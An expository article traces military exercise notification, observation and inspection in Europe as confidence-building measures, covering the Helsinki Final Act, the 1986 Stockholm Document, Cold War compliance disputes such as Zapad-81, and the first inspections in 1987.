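# Advance notice and observation of military exercises as confidence-building measures

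## What are exercise notification and observation, and what problem do they address?

Under notification and observation arrangements, a state that plans a large military exercise tells other states in advance and, if the exercise exceeds a certain size, also invites them to send officers to watch. Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and nearly every country in Europe, agreed on the first such rules in 1975 at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They and their successors have rewritten the rules several times since. Diplomats class notification and observation as confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps that let states check that military activity is not preparation for attack.

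### An exercise or an attack

Armies have to practise moving and fighting in large formations, which from outside looks much like the start of a war. The U.S. Department of State's edition of the rules that the CSCE states adopted in 1986, *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), lists five phases of an exercise: transfer, deployment, concentration of forces, active exercise and recovery. An invading army also goes through the first three. Units leave their barracks, trains carry tanks towards a border, and field headquarters start to transmit. A neighbour with good satellites can detect most of this, but it cannot tell what order the troops will receive once they have assembled. The government that sent them may not have decided yet, or may change its mind once the force is in place.

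The neighbour can react or wait, and either choice can go badly. Reacting means calling up reserves, moving its own units forward and asking allies for help. If the exercise was only an exercise, the first state now sees an army assembling across its border and must judge whether that army plans to attack. This can lead to a crisis that neither government wanted. Waiting avoids that risk, but if the exercise was a cover for an attack, the neighbour has lost the days it most needed to prepare a defence.

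Russian exercises have given neighbours cause for both justified and false alarm. In *Beyond Zapad 2017*, Litzenberger (2017) writes that Russia masked its occupation of Crimea in February 2014 by ordering 150,000 troops in the military district bordering Ukraine into an exercise without notice. In 2017, many analysts feared that Zapad, a Russian exercise held mainly in Belarus, would become a pretext for aggression or leave Russian troops in Belarus permanently, but neither happened. Litzenberger was the second-ranking American diplomat at NATO in those years and writes as a critic of Russia, but the two cases still show why a neighbour cannot treat every exercise as a threat or every exercise as harmless.

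### The terms, with an example

The idea of easing this problem by agreement is older than the CSCE. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures*, a confidential paper of February 1979, traces it to the early 1950s. In 1955 the United States proposed "open skies", under which it and the Soviet Union would exchange data on their forces and photograph each other's territory from the air. By the 1960s governments were discussing notice of manoeuvres, fixed observation posts and mobile teams of observers. The NATO study defines a confidence-building measure broadly, as anything that reduces misunderstanding and tension between states, whether by openness about forces and their purposes or by limits on what forces may do. The European rules on exercises rely mainly on openness. Since 1986 the European texts have used the term "confidence- and security-building measure".

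Five more terms recur throughout the subject:

- *Notification* is a formal message to the other participating states that gives the size, place, dates and purpose of an exercise.
- *Observation* is the host's invitation to other states to watch an exercise above a set size.
- *Inspection* is a visit that another state demands at short notice. The host does not choose the moment.
- A *threshold* is the number of troops or weapons at which a duty begins.
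- The *zone of application* is the territory in which the rules of an agreement apply.

Northland and Southland are imaginary European neighbours under the rules of 1986. Northland plans to exercise a division of 18,000 troops near their common border, which is in Europe and therefore inside the zone of application. The exercise exceeds the notification threshold of 13,000 troops, so Northland must notify every other participating state in writing at least 42 days before the start. It also exceeds the observation threshold of 17,000, so Northland must send an invitation with the notice, and Southland may send two observers. Northland has to brief them daily, drive them around the area and show them its main combat units, so that they can confirm that the activity is "non-threatening in character".

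Suppose Southland then hears of tank columns in a district that the notice did not mention. It can demand to inspect an area of its choice. Northland must reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The notice, the invitation and the inspection are all confidence-building measures. If Northland had exercised 12,000 troops with few tanks, it would not have had to notify its neighbours or invite observers. The Soviet Union would also have been exempt for an exercise of 18,000 troops in Siberia, because the zone ended at the Urals.

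Real observation follows the same outline. Litzenberger mentions that western militaries opened Saber Guardian, an American-led exercise of some 25,000 troops in 2017, to observers under the later rules. Those rules provide for briefings on the scenario, conversations with individual soldiers and flights over the exercise.

### The CSCE, the OSCE and their texts

The CSCE began as a negotiation and had no permanent institutions. In 1954 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed a treaty on collective security in Europe that would give the United States only observer status. According to the U.S. Department of State, NATO's members insisted that the United States and Canada take part as full partners and that human rights be on the agenda. The conference opened in Helsinki in July 1973. On 1 August 1975 the 35 states signed the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), better known as the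 Helsinki Final Act. It is a long document that covers borders, trade, science and human contacts, and its passage on exercises takes up about two pages.

The conference grew into a standing body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states. Dodis, the Swiss research centre for diplomatic documents, dates the OSCE's establishment to 1994, and the organization has used its current name since 1995. Its Forum for Security Co-operation in Vienna handles military matters. Every participating state has a seat in the forum, and decisions require consensus.

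The rules on exercises have been set out in seven successive texts. Each one since 1990 has been called the Vienna Document, and each new edition has incorporated the measures of the one before. For example, the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990) kept the 1986 notification thresholds and added new duties. The table follows von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, for the editions of the 1990s; von Arx co-ordinated the talks on a revised document in 2011. The dates of the thresholds come from the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, an article on the newly issued edition.

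| Year | Text | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | First notice of exercises above 25,000 troops; observers at the host's discretion |
| 1986 | Stockholm Document | Politically binding notification, observation and inspection across the whole of Europe |
| 1990 | Vienna Document | Yearly exchange of data on forces, weapons and budgets; a procedure for demanding an explanation of unusual military activity |
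| 1992 | Vienna Document | Fifteen new participating states; last change to the numerical thresholds |
| 1994 | Vienna Document | Further criteria for notification and observation |
| 1999 | Vienna Document | A chapter on regional measures |
| 2011 | Vienna Document | Revised procedures for inspections and visits; a commitment to reissue the text at least every five years |

The latest edition of the text dates from 2011, but its thresholds still reflect the armies of 1992, which were far larger than those most European states have kept since.

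### What kind of commitment this is

All seven texts are political commitments, not treaties. In 1979, NATO officials described the measures in the Final Act as a commitment that governments had made at the highest level but that imposed no legal obligations. In 1986 the participating states chose the phrase "politically binding", which is still used. If a state fails to send a notice, it breaks its commitment to the other governments. They can complain, demand an explanation or publicise the failure, but they cannot take the state to court for breach of a treaty.

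The ban on attacking a neighbour, by contrast, is a legal duty. At Stockholm the same states recorded that breaching the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force violates international law. A government that invades under cover of an unannounced exercise therefore breaks the law by invading, but not by failing to announce the exercise, which it had only promised to do.

The weaker form has a practical advantage. Changes to the Vienna Document normally take effect on the day the Forum adopts them, as the OSCE explains, without the national ratifications that an amended treaty would usually need. But the rules hold only as long as governments want them to. Von Arx, who calls the Vienna Document a success story, reports that participating states widely agree it cannot make up for a lack of political will.

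These measures also do not reduce arms. In the example above, Northland keeps every tank it brought to the border and may bring more next year if it gives notice. Von Arx contrasts this with the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which legally required 30 states to keep their weapons within limits and make reductions. That treaty capped battle tanks in the area it covered at 40,000. The Vienna Document sets no such cap. Its thresholds mark the size at which a state must tell others what it is doing, so that neighbours can predict military activity.

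NATO deliberately separated confidence-building measures from restrictions on military activity. In the preparations for the CSCE, its members kept such restrictions out of their proposals, and those in the alliance's integrated command made sure that nothing would hamper their own exercises or their plans for reinforcing Europe. West Germany's delegation argued early in the process that confidence-building measures involve no reductions and take no sovereignty from any state. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never accepted the separation.

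Some confidence-building measures also restrict military activity. Under the Stockholm Document, a state may not hold an exercise of more than 75,000 troops unless it has told the other participating states by mid-November two calendar years before. This limits what an army may do at short notice, but not its size or equipment.

### Three purposes

Governments have claimed three purposes for notification and observation: preventing war by misunderstanding, making surprise attack harder, and restraining intimidation by massed troops. Later sections test each claim separately against the record because the claims rest on different assumptions about the state holding the exercise.

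In 1975, the CSCE states put the most emphasis on preventing war by misunderstanding. They warned of the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities which could give rise to apprehension", particularly where states lack clear and timely information, and repeated the point in 1986. This purpose assumes that the exercising state has no plan to attack and wants its neighbours to know that. In that case, both sides gain from the notice, so neither has much reason to cheat. They need announcements to be routine so that nobody has to ask for reassurance in the middle of a crisis.

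Surprise attack is harder to address because the exercising state may be hostile and its notice may be false. The NATO study lists surprise attack among the dangers that concerned governments in the 1960s, and in 2011 the OSCE still described the Vienna Document as an early-warning tool. Any protection the rules give against a hostile state comes more from checking its notice than from the notice itself. A government that wants to use a large exercise to launch an attack has to accept foreign officers among its troops, disguise the size of the force, or break the rules openly and alert its neighbours. These measures cannot stop an army. At best they give the defender some time, and only if the defender acts on what it learns.

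The western allies were worried about intimidation from the beginning. When they prepared for the conference in 1972, they named the ambiguity of Soviet military activity and the Soviet tendency to put military pressure on other European states as major sources of instability in Europe. In the Final Act, the participating states accordingly agreed to refrain from "any manifestation of force" meant to make another state renounce its sovereign rights. The U.S. Department of State notes that the language they adopted at Stockholm in 1986 also denied the validity of the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in other socialist countries.

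It is less obvious how notification could help against intimidation. A government that masses troops to frighten a neighbour wants the neighbour to know about it, and formally notifying every capital in Europe may even be part of the threat. Long lead times help more, because a state that must announce its largest exercises over a year ahead cannot improvise one for a quarrel that broke out last month without breaking a political commitment. Observers can also reduce some of the uncertainty that makes intimidation effective. Litzenberger suspects that Russia values this uncertainty because it keeps western governments guessing about its intentions, and that it may see provocative exercises as a better deterrent than reassuring ones. If he is right, a state like this has little interest in the confidence these measures are meant to build.

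## What did the Helsinki Final Act ask for, and what did states do?

In the Final Act, the CSCE states promised to notify one another of any exercise of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days before it began. The terms are in the Act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*. The notice was to give the exercise's name, purpose, size, place and dates, the states taking part and the types of forces. Amphibious and airborne troops counted towards the 25,000, but purely naval or air exercises of any size needed no notice. A state that arranged an exercise at short notice had only to tell the others as early as it could before the start.

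The states promised less about other military activities. They "may" give notice of smaller exercises and, at their own discretion, of major military movements, meaning transfers of troops outside an exercise. *CSCE/CBM's* (1977), a secret US State Department background paper on Soviet policy, points out that the Act uses "will" for notice of large exercises and for invitations to observers, which made these look less optional. But the signatories also wrote in the preamble that notice of large exercises "rests upon a voluntary basis".

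The host state decided which countries to invite, how many observers to admit and the conditions of their visit. The Act did not tie invitations to advance notice, so a state could announce an exercise of 60,000 troops, invite nobody and still comply.

A separate rule limited where the Soviet Union had to give notice. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to notify only exercises within 250 kilometres of a frontier shared with or facing another European participant. A Soviet exercise of 100,000 troops around Moscow needed no notice, because Moscow lies far outside that strip, whereas West Germany had to report any exercise above 25,000 troops anywhere on its territory. Even inside the strip, no notice was required if the area also adjoined the border of a non-European state outside the CSCE, which exempted part of the Caucasus. The strip included the ground on which an army would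 assemble to invade a neighbour, but not the districts from which reinforcements would come.

### What each side wanted

The US State Department called the measures "essentially an American invention", intended to bring military realities into a conference about détente. NATO members similarly wanted something concrete on a security agenda that otherwise consisted of declarations. They also hoped to counter Soviet propaganda and give the East European and neutral states more independence. They ranked specific military benefits below these political aims. They wanted measures whose observance they could check without an onerous verification system, so the western side did not make inspection a condition of agreement.

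The Soviet government would have preferred to keep specific military measures off the agenda. According to the American analysis, it accepted them partly to secure the Final Act, and then bargained to limit them. When other delegations proposed 60 days' notice, Soviet negotiators offered five. Their military advisers suspected that notices and observers would serve western intelligence, and at times could practically overrule the diplomats. In the last days of the talks, the Soviet leadership wanted to finish and apparently bypassed the military. The Soviet armed forces then had to carry out rules about which they still had serious reservations.

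Darilek (1998) gives the neutral and non-aligned states more of the credit. In his account, neither superpower really welcomed the measures, while the neutrals championed them because they resented being excluded from the two alliances' talks in Vienna on reducing forces and wanted more than declarations of principle. The idea may still have been American in origin, since a government can propose a measure and then do little to strengthen it. Switzerland, itself a neutral, later refused any duty to give notice of exercises of fewer than 18,000 troops, citing its territorial security.

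These positions explain the weak result. The states with the strongest interest in a firmer rule had the least power to obtain one. The Soviet Union could withhold its consent to the whole Act, NATO wanted to protect its own exercises, and both superpowers preferred voluntary measures.

### Notices and invitations up to 1979

NATO's 1979 study lists the notices that governments had sent since Helsinki. Spain, which had not yet joined the alliance, appears with the neutrals.

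| Group | Exercises above 25,000 troops notified | Of these, with observers invited | Smaller exercises notified | Of these, with observers invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 13 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Warsaw Pact | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral and non-aligned | 1 | 1 | 7 | Most |

As far as NATO could tell, every participating state had notified all its exercises above the threshold. The groups differed more in what they did voluntarily. Both of the smaller Warsaw Pact exercises were Hungarian, and Hungary announced one a day ahead and the other on the day it began. Romania argued for stronger measures at CSCE meetings but had not notified any exercises of its own.

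The Soviet Union sent its first notice on 4 January 1976. It called foreign military attachés to the defence ministry on a Sunday, exactly 21 days before Kavkaz, an exercise in the Caucasus, and gave its size as "about 25,000" troops. The notice contained what the Final Act required, but much less than western governments had been supplying. The Soviet Union invited observers from Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia, treated them courteously and showed them little of military interest. It did the same for a second exercise near Leningrad in June, with observers from five northern countries.

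In 1975, Western newspapers accused the Warsaw Pact of trimming exercises to stay just under the threshold of 25,000 troops. NATO (1975) found no evidence of evasion, although it admitted that the size of eastern exercises was hard to estimate. The US State Department agreed, and suspected that the two exercises of 1976 may have been well below the threshold and that the Soviet government may have announced them anyway to build up a record of compliance. The Americans could not check this because they had no right to go and count the troops.

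The alliances differed more clearly in how they treated observers than in how many notices they gave. NATO members usually invited all or many of the CSCE states and gave observers up to 40 hours, with briefings and access to troops. Observers at Warsaw Pact exercises often had only a few hours and watched prepared demonstrations. Soviet practice improved somewhat from the second half of 1977, when the Soviet Union invited more countries and accepted an invitation to a NATO exercise for the first time. It still invited nobody to Soviet exercises on its allies' territory, where its forces were closest to NATO.

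The western record had gaps too. For exercises in West Germany, NATO hosts invited only representatives already accredited in Bonn, where the Soviet Union had no military attaché until late 1976. The United States also regularly sent troops across the Atlantic to exercise in Germany, in deployments called Reforger. According to Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, officials in Washington believed they could avoid giving notice of Reforger by calling it a "movement" instead of a manoeuvre. The blog infers that the United States probably gave no notice in 1983 either, when it flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe before a NATO rehearsal of nuclear release that alarmed Moscow.

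That inference is weak, because the American cables from 1983 were still classified and NATO's list includes Reforger 75, with 32 days' notice. But there seems to have been some doubt about Reforger 75's status. In March 1978 the British defence secretary told Parliament that NATO had announced seven exercises of more than 25,000 troops, the non-aligned states one and the Warsaw Pact six (Hansard, 1978). NATO's list gives eight for its members by then, and leaving out Reforger 75 would explain the difference.

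The states reviewed this record at Belgrade between October 1977 and March 1978. Western and neutral delegations proposed fuller notices, better treatment of observers and notice of major military movements. The Soviet Union and its allies, except Romania, replied that two years had not given them enough experience to justify any change, and that more detailed notices would serve intelligence purposes. They proposed instead to cap exercises at 50,000 to 60,000 troops. NATO presumed that the cap appealed to Moscow because only western countries then held exercises that large. The meeting adopted no new measures.

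### The Polish crisis and Zapad-81

Strikes in Poland in the summer of 1980 led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that the Soviet leadership regarded as a threat to communist rule. The crisis lasted until the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. A large exercise near Poland during the crisis could be training, pressure on Warsaw or preparation to intervene, and other governments needed details to judge which.

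NATO (1980) records two Warsaw Pact notices in 1980, both for exercises in East Germany, which borders Poland. One covered a Soviet exercise of about 30,000 troops from 10 to 16 July. The other covered Brotherhood in Arms 80, a joint exercise of about 40,000 troops in September, when Solidarity was forming. Both notices were vague about the area and the units taking part, and East Germany gave no exact dates for the September exercise. A neighbour therefore could not use that notice to tell whether the troops had stayed longer than planned, one of the few warning signs a notice can provide. The hosts invited no observers to either exercise.

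From 4 to 12 September 1981 the Soviet Union held the exercise Zapad-81 in the west of its territory. It exceeded the notification threshold, and Moscow sent a notice. NATO (1981) called Zapad-81 the most noteworthy security event since its previous review and recorded a controversy over whether the notice was complete. The United States decided that it was not. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress on seven disputes over Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. The accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984) classes the "inadequate notification" of Zapad-81 as a violation of the Final Act but does not list the missing items. It treats this as a breach of a political commitment, unlike the breaches of law it alleges elsewhere, such as Soviet involvement in the use of toxin weapons.

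American officials had raised all seven disputes with Moscow and reported that the Soviet government was unwilling to meet their basic concerns. A year later, Reagan repeated the finding in a message in the Reagan Library (1985), complaining that Moscow had neither given satisfactory explanations nor taken sufficient corrective action. Both documents give only the American side and quote no Soviet reply, but they show how little an objecting state could achieve. The finding was published more than two years after the exercise, too late to warn Poland or anyone else, and had no practical consequence for the Soviet Union.

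The rules also did not cover a danger that was acute in 1980 and 1981. A government could move an army up to the Polish border and keep it there without giving notice, as long as it did not call this an exercise. The Final Act left notice of troop movements to each state's discretion, and no state gave notice of a major one in the years that NATO's study covers.

### What voluntary notice achieved without verification

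Eastern practice changed little after Zapad-81. NATO (1982) reports that the Warsaw Pact announced Shield 82, an exercise in Bulgaria, 21 days ahead. In 1985, according to a British parliamentary answer in Hansard (1985), the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia held a joint exercise in May without observers. Notice of a Soviet and East German exercise in July gave minimal details, and again no observers were invited. The Soviet Union did invite observers from some countries, including smaller NATO members, to another exercise that month in the south of its territory.

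When the Stockholm talks ended in 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* described ten years of compliance as ranging from "spotty to non-existent". This is too harsh on notices of large exercises, which both alliances sent regularly, but closer to the truth about observers. NATO's more measured 1979 study called the Warsaw Pact's acceptance of advance notice an important step for a secretive military, but said it was too early to tell whether the measures had increased confidence. It predicted that they would contribute little to resolving a crisis.

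The Polish crisis confirmed that expectation. States kept a voluntary promise when they had little to lose by it, and Moscow could send a few lines to foreign attachés three weeks ahead without revealing anything it wanted to hide. It disclosed least about its forces in East Germany and during the Polish crisis, the cases in which its neighbours most needed information. Other governments could complain about a notice that lacked detail, but they had no agreed way to find out what it omitted. They had to rely on their own intelligence, which the neutral and smaller states were least likely to have.

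Over the decade, western governments found specific faults to correct. Robert Barry, who led the American delegation at Stockholm, listed them in a congressional hearing, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986). He said the Helsinki rules had covered manoeuvres but not other concentrations of troops, had left most of the European Soviet Union outside the zone, and had made observers optional. He thought the most important change was that states could now demand an inspection which the host had no right to refuse.

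## What did the Stockholm Document of 1986 make mandatory?

In the Stockholm Document, the 35 CSCE states made most of their voluntary Helsinki measures mandatory. From 1 January 1987, each state had to give 42 days' notice of large military activities, send the others a calendar of planned activities every November, invite observers to the largest activities and admit inspectors on demand. The commitment was still political rather than legal, but host states could no longer choose whether to admit observers or inspectors.

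The duties applied throughout Europe as far as the Urals, so the Soviet Union lost its exemption for exercises more than 250 kilometres from a frontier. In written answers to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, Barry reported that Moscow had used this exemption to answer American protests about Zapad-81, saying that the exercise took place outside the 250-kilometre strip. He also wrote that Moscow had given no notice of the exercise, but NATO's review of 1981 records a notice that may have been incomplete.

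### Notices, observers and the calendar

The thresholds in the U.S. Department of State's edition of the text depend on the kind of activity:

| Activity | 42 days' notice from | Observers from |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise of land forces | 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks | 17,000 troops |
| Troops arriving in the zone or concentrating inside it | 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks | 17,000 troops, once concentrated |
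| Amphibious landing or parachute assault | 3,000 troops | 5,000 troops |

Land forces count only if they form a division or at least two brigades or regiments. Barry thought this test made the rule easier to verify, presumably because intelligence services can identify a division more easily than they can count its soldiers. The number of tanks can trigger the duty to give notice but not the duty to invite observers, so a state could exercise 400 tanks with 12,000 troops without inviting anyone. Norway demanded the lower thresholds for landings, according to the Los Angeles Times, because it had to defend its Arctic north against large Soviet forces on the Kola Peninsula.

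The rule on arrivals and concentrations closed the gap that had mattered most during the Polish crisis, because governments now had to give notice when they massed troops near a border, whatever they called the activity. It also settled American doubts about Reforger, since troops flown across the Atlantic now counted when they arrived in the zone.

States also agreed that a notice must give the number of troops from each country, the number and type of divisions, and the numbers of tanks, heavy artillery pieces and helicopters. It must also give the dates and map coordinates of every phase, from the first transfer of troops to their recovery. This is far more than Soviet notices had disclosed under the Final Act. But a state does not have to name the divisions. Barry regretted this because western governments had been naming theirs since 1975.

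Each of the other 34 states may send two observers, so a host may have to accommodate 68 people. The host must let them watch from the time the exercise first reaches 17,000 troops until it falls below that number for the last time, which rules out the few-hour visits that Warsaw Pact hosts had preferred. Observers may bring their own binoculars if the host examines and approves them. The host does not have to show them restricted sites. Exercises that begin without warning to the troops are exempt from the 42-day notice requirement, an exception western governments themselves wanted.

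The Stockholm Document required each state to send the others, by 15 November each year, a calendar of its notifiable activities for the following year. The calendar gave the purpose, area, size and level of command of each activity, and a 14-day period in which it would start. A state could add exercises later, though these "should be as few as possible" and could not involve more than 40,000 troops. A state had to announce any exercise of more than 75,000 troops by 15 November two calendar years before it took place.

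Governments and newspapers usually summarised these two rules as one and two years' notice, which is only roughly right. An exercise held in early January could be announced as little as seven weeks ahead if it involved 50,000 troops, and about thirteen months ahead if it involved 80,000. Even so, the rules would have constrained the Soviet Union in 1981. To hold Zapad-81 with some 100,000 troops, it would have had to announce the exercise by 15 November 1979, months before the Polish strikes began. It could still have held an exercise planned that early, but it could not have expanded a smaller one to that size in response to Solidarity without breaking the rule.

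### An inspection from request to report

Any participating state may ask to inspect part of another state's territory in the zone if it doubts that the host is complying. It must give its reasons, but the host cannot refuse or delay the inspection by disputing them. The request also gives the area's coordinates, the preferred point of entry, and whether the team wants to work from the ground, the air or both. Every other participating state receives a copy of the request and the reply, so they would all know if the host stalled.

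The host state must agree to an inspection request within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. The team has up to four inspectors, who may split into two groups and use their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Officers of the host state accompany them throughout. The inspectors may return to any part of the area as often as they like, but they must finish within 48 hours of arriving in the area. Their government then sends a report to all the participating states.

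The inspectors may enter and survey an area as large as an army-level exercise would need. They may also inspect foreign troops inside the area, so a Soviet team in West Germany could look at American units. The host may keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles, aircraft and sites that are normally closed. In practice, an inspector can count the tanks in a field but cannot climb into one or enter the barracks behind them. The states agreed to keep restricted areas few and small, and not to use them to block inspection of ground where a notifiable activity could take place.

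No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The limit was the same for every state, so the Soviet Union, with by far the largest territory in the zone, had to accept no more inspections than Luxembourg. The 16 members of NATO together could inspect Soviet territory at most three times a year. In a statement annexed to the document, the chairman recorded that states would not use their alliances to get round the purposes of the system. This was presumably meant to stop a state from having its allies use up its three inspections.

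Members of Congress asked Barry whether 36 hours was too long, given how quickly Soviet troops might move into Budapest or Warsaw. He replied that the Soviet Union had needed much longer to prepare its moves against Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and during the Polish crisis. He expected inspections to help deter another such operation, but not to prevent one. If inspectors found a violation, the other states could suspend their obligations under the document, but Barry named no stronger penalty. He considered inspection essential mainly because it was the only means of verification open to all 35 states, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites.

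### How the states reached agreement

The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, when relations between the superpowers were frozen. Within a week, NATO's members proposed six measures, including 45 days' notice, observers at every notified activity and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted declarations instead, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, dismissed inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*.

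The Soviet military had its own reasons for secrecy. In *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, Lundin (2019) retells a story from the memoirs of Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation. Grinevsky tried to convince Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, that openness would expose NATO's aggressive policies. Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent joint exercise that showed five arrows running into West Germany and hatching where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. He explained that the army did not intend to wait for an attack, so it practised offensives and could not reveal its exercises without revealing its plans. Grinevsky published this account only in 2009, but it fits Soviet officers' resistance to openness since the Helsinki talks.

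For about eighteen months the delegations argued over whether to negotiate practical measures at all. In 1985 they agreed to concentrate on measures that were militarily significant and verifiable. The November summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, gave the talks further momentum.

The states also disagreed about ships and aircraft. Romania in particular wanted notice of naval movements. The United States refused because it wanted its fleets to move freely and unpredictably in the Mediterranean and the North Sea. East and West disagreed over air activity until July 1986, when a deal removed what the Los Angeles Times described as a main stumbling block. In the final text, air and naval forces count only as part of an activity involving troops on land or a landing. A notice must cover air forces if the plan includes 200 or more sorties, and must mention any naval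 gunfire in support of troops ashore. As under the Final Act, a naval exercise without a landing or an air exercise without ground troops needs no notice, whatever its size.

The Soviet Union gave way on inspection in the last month of the talks. On 19 August 1986 Grinevsky told the conference that his government could agree to on-site inspections, and he later told reporters that it would accept one or two a year. At the end of August Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had succeeded Ogarkov, came to Stockholm to confirm it. No chief of the Soviet General Staff had visited a western country before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm*. Akhromeyev, who addressed the delegates as a deputy defence minister, offered two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, but excluded restricted military areas.

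NATO asked for five inspections a year and suggested using aircraft from neutral countries. Its diplomats feared that a host might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. On 17 September, two days before the deadline, the New York Times published a leak that Washington was prepared to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry called the leak damaging but doubted that he would have won the point even without it, because the eastern delegations planned to avoid drafting the proposal until time ran out. The final text leaves the choice of aircraft to agreement between the two states, which in effect lets the host insist on its own. In return, the inspectors choose the route, speed and altitude, and one of them may check the navigation instruments to determine the aircraft's position.

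The delegates stopped the conference clock on the evening of 19 September, settled the thresholds on Sunday the 21st and adopted the document the next day. Most of the numbers were compromises. NATO had wanted to require both notice and observers for exercises of at least 6,000 troops, and the Soviet Union for those of at least 18,000. They agreed on 13,000 for notice, roughly halfway, and 17,000 for observers, close to the Soviet figure. They also agreed on three inspections a year. NATO failed to obtain a yearly exchange of information on the organisation and location of forces. The United States opened none of its territory, because the zone covered only Europe.

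Moscow had a diplomatic reason to compromise because it wanted the next CSCE meeting, due to open in Vienna that autumn, to approve a European disarmament conference. American negotiators believed Moscow knew this would not happen without a result in Stockholm. Barry had said from the outset that he would refuse a package of minor, unverifiable measures, and he felt that this threat became more credible after the United States blocked a document at a CSCE meeting in Bern.

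In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), President Reagan welcomed the first East-West accord in which the Soviet Union agreed to inspection of military activities on its territory. He added that verifying cuts in forces would require very different inspections.

### The first years in practice

In 1987 governments gave notice of nearly 60 exercises, about a third of them large enough to require observers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987). By comparison, NATO counted 47 notices in the first three and a half years after Helsinki, half of them for smaller exercises that states announced voluntarily. Between April and October some 30 NATO staff officers watched nine Warsaw Pact exercises, and about 40 Warsaw Pact officers watched eight in the West.

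Western experts had expected the Warsaw Pact alone to announce about 80 exercises a year, with 10 to 15 open to observers. The number open to observers came close to this estimate, but the number of notices was much lower than expected. The experts may have overestimated eastern activity, or the Warsaw Pact may have kept more of its exercises below 13,000 troops, but the totals do not show which. The calendars were public, and SIPRI (1988), the Stockholm peace research institute, printed the one for 1988 in its yearbook.

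The United States first used its right of inspection in 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Moscow had announced 15,000 troops, enough to require notice but too few to require observers. American intelligence knew that parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division were taking part, and suspected that the true figure was higher. The Soviet authorities agreed to the inspection almost immediately. Four American army officers flew in from Frankfurt, collecting a Soviet navigator on the way, and spent two days touring the area in Soviet jeeps and helicopters. They did not enter any headquarters or see any communications units, but they were satisfied that the exercise was no larger than Moscow had announced.

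The Soviet Union later inspected an exercise in Turkey. In August 1988, four West German officers inspected Soviet and East German troops in East Germany, and a Soviet team carried out an inspection in West Germany the following month.

Hosts differed in how much they showed observers. A West German officer at NATO found the Polish military the most cooperative, while Soviet officers kept strictly to the rules, pointing out command posts without letting observers inside. NATO hosts admitted Warsaw Pact observers to command posts for map briefings but kept them out of communications facilities. The West German officer said NATO had learned little new about Warsaw Pact forces. He thought it more important at this stage that the visits had taken place without arguments and that observers had received the access the rules required. George Younger, the British defence secretary, told Parliament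 in December 1987 that he too was satisfied with the inspection arrangements (Hansard, 1987).

Lundin, who observed several of the West German exercises as a Swedish diplomat, noticed that western commanders worried about having foreigners present while reinforcements deployed. Under the old voluntary system, officers had joked that CBM stood for "calorie building meals", because hosts fed observers well and told them little. Now some Soviet and East German officers were visiting the West and meeting its soldiers for the first time. Lundin remembers an East German colonel asking a West German tank soldier where he came from. The soldier answered "drüben", meaning from the other side of the border, and the group fell silent.

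### Did the rules change behaviour, or did Gorbachev?

Soviet practice was clearly better in 1987 than during the Polish crisis, and binding rules may be the reason. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that any state massing forces, for whatever purpose, would now have to account for them promptly and accept inspection, and that this reduced the remote but significant risk of surprise attack. That claim was too confident, given three inspections a year and a delay of up to 36 hours before each. Lundin thinks that so few inspections mattered more as a sign that states intended to comply than as protection against surprise attack.

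The other explanation is that Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, which led to both the agreement and the better behaviour. The timing supports this, since NATO had proposed most of the measures in January 1984 but the Soviet Union accepted inspection only after its leadership changed. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the decision to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the negotiator in Stockholm, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Lundin writes that the new leadership gave its marshals harsh instructions to accept the measures. Leaders who had overruled their generals to reach the agreement were also likely to make them comply with it.

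Gorbachev's general wish for better relations did not produce the agreement on its own. Hotta finds that he announced ambitious initiatives in January 1986 while Soviet diplomacy changed little in practice, and that the Chernobyl accident that April was not the decisive cause either. Soviet officials still had to decide what to open and to whom, and the western proposals gave them specific measures to accept or reject. In 1987 they followed the agreed text closely, admitting the inspectors and observers they had promised to admit but keeping them out of command posts, which they had not promised to show. This suggests that policy explains why Moscow agreed and complied, while the rules determined much of what it disclosed. The rules also bound states that Gorbachev did not control, such as Turkey, and western armies whose commanders had misgivings about observers.

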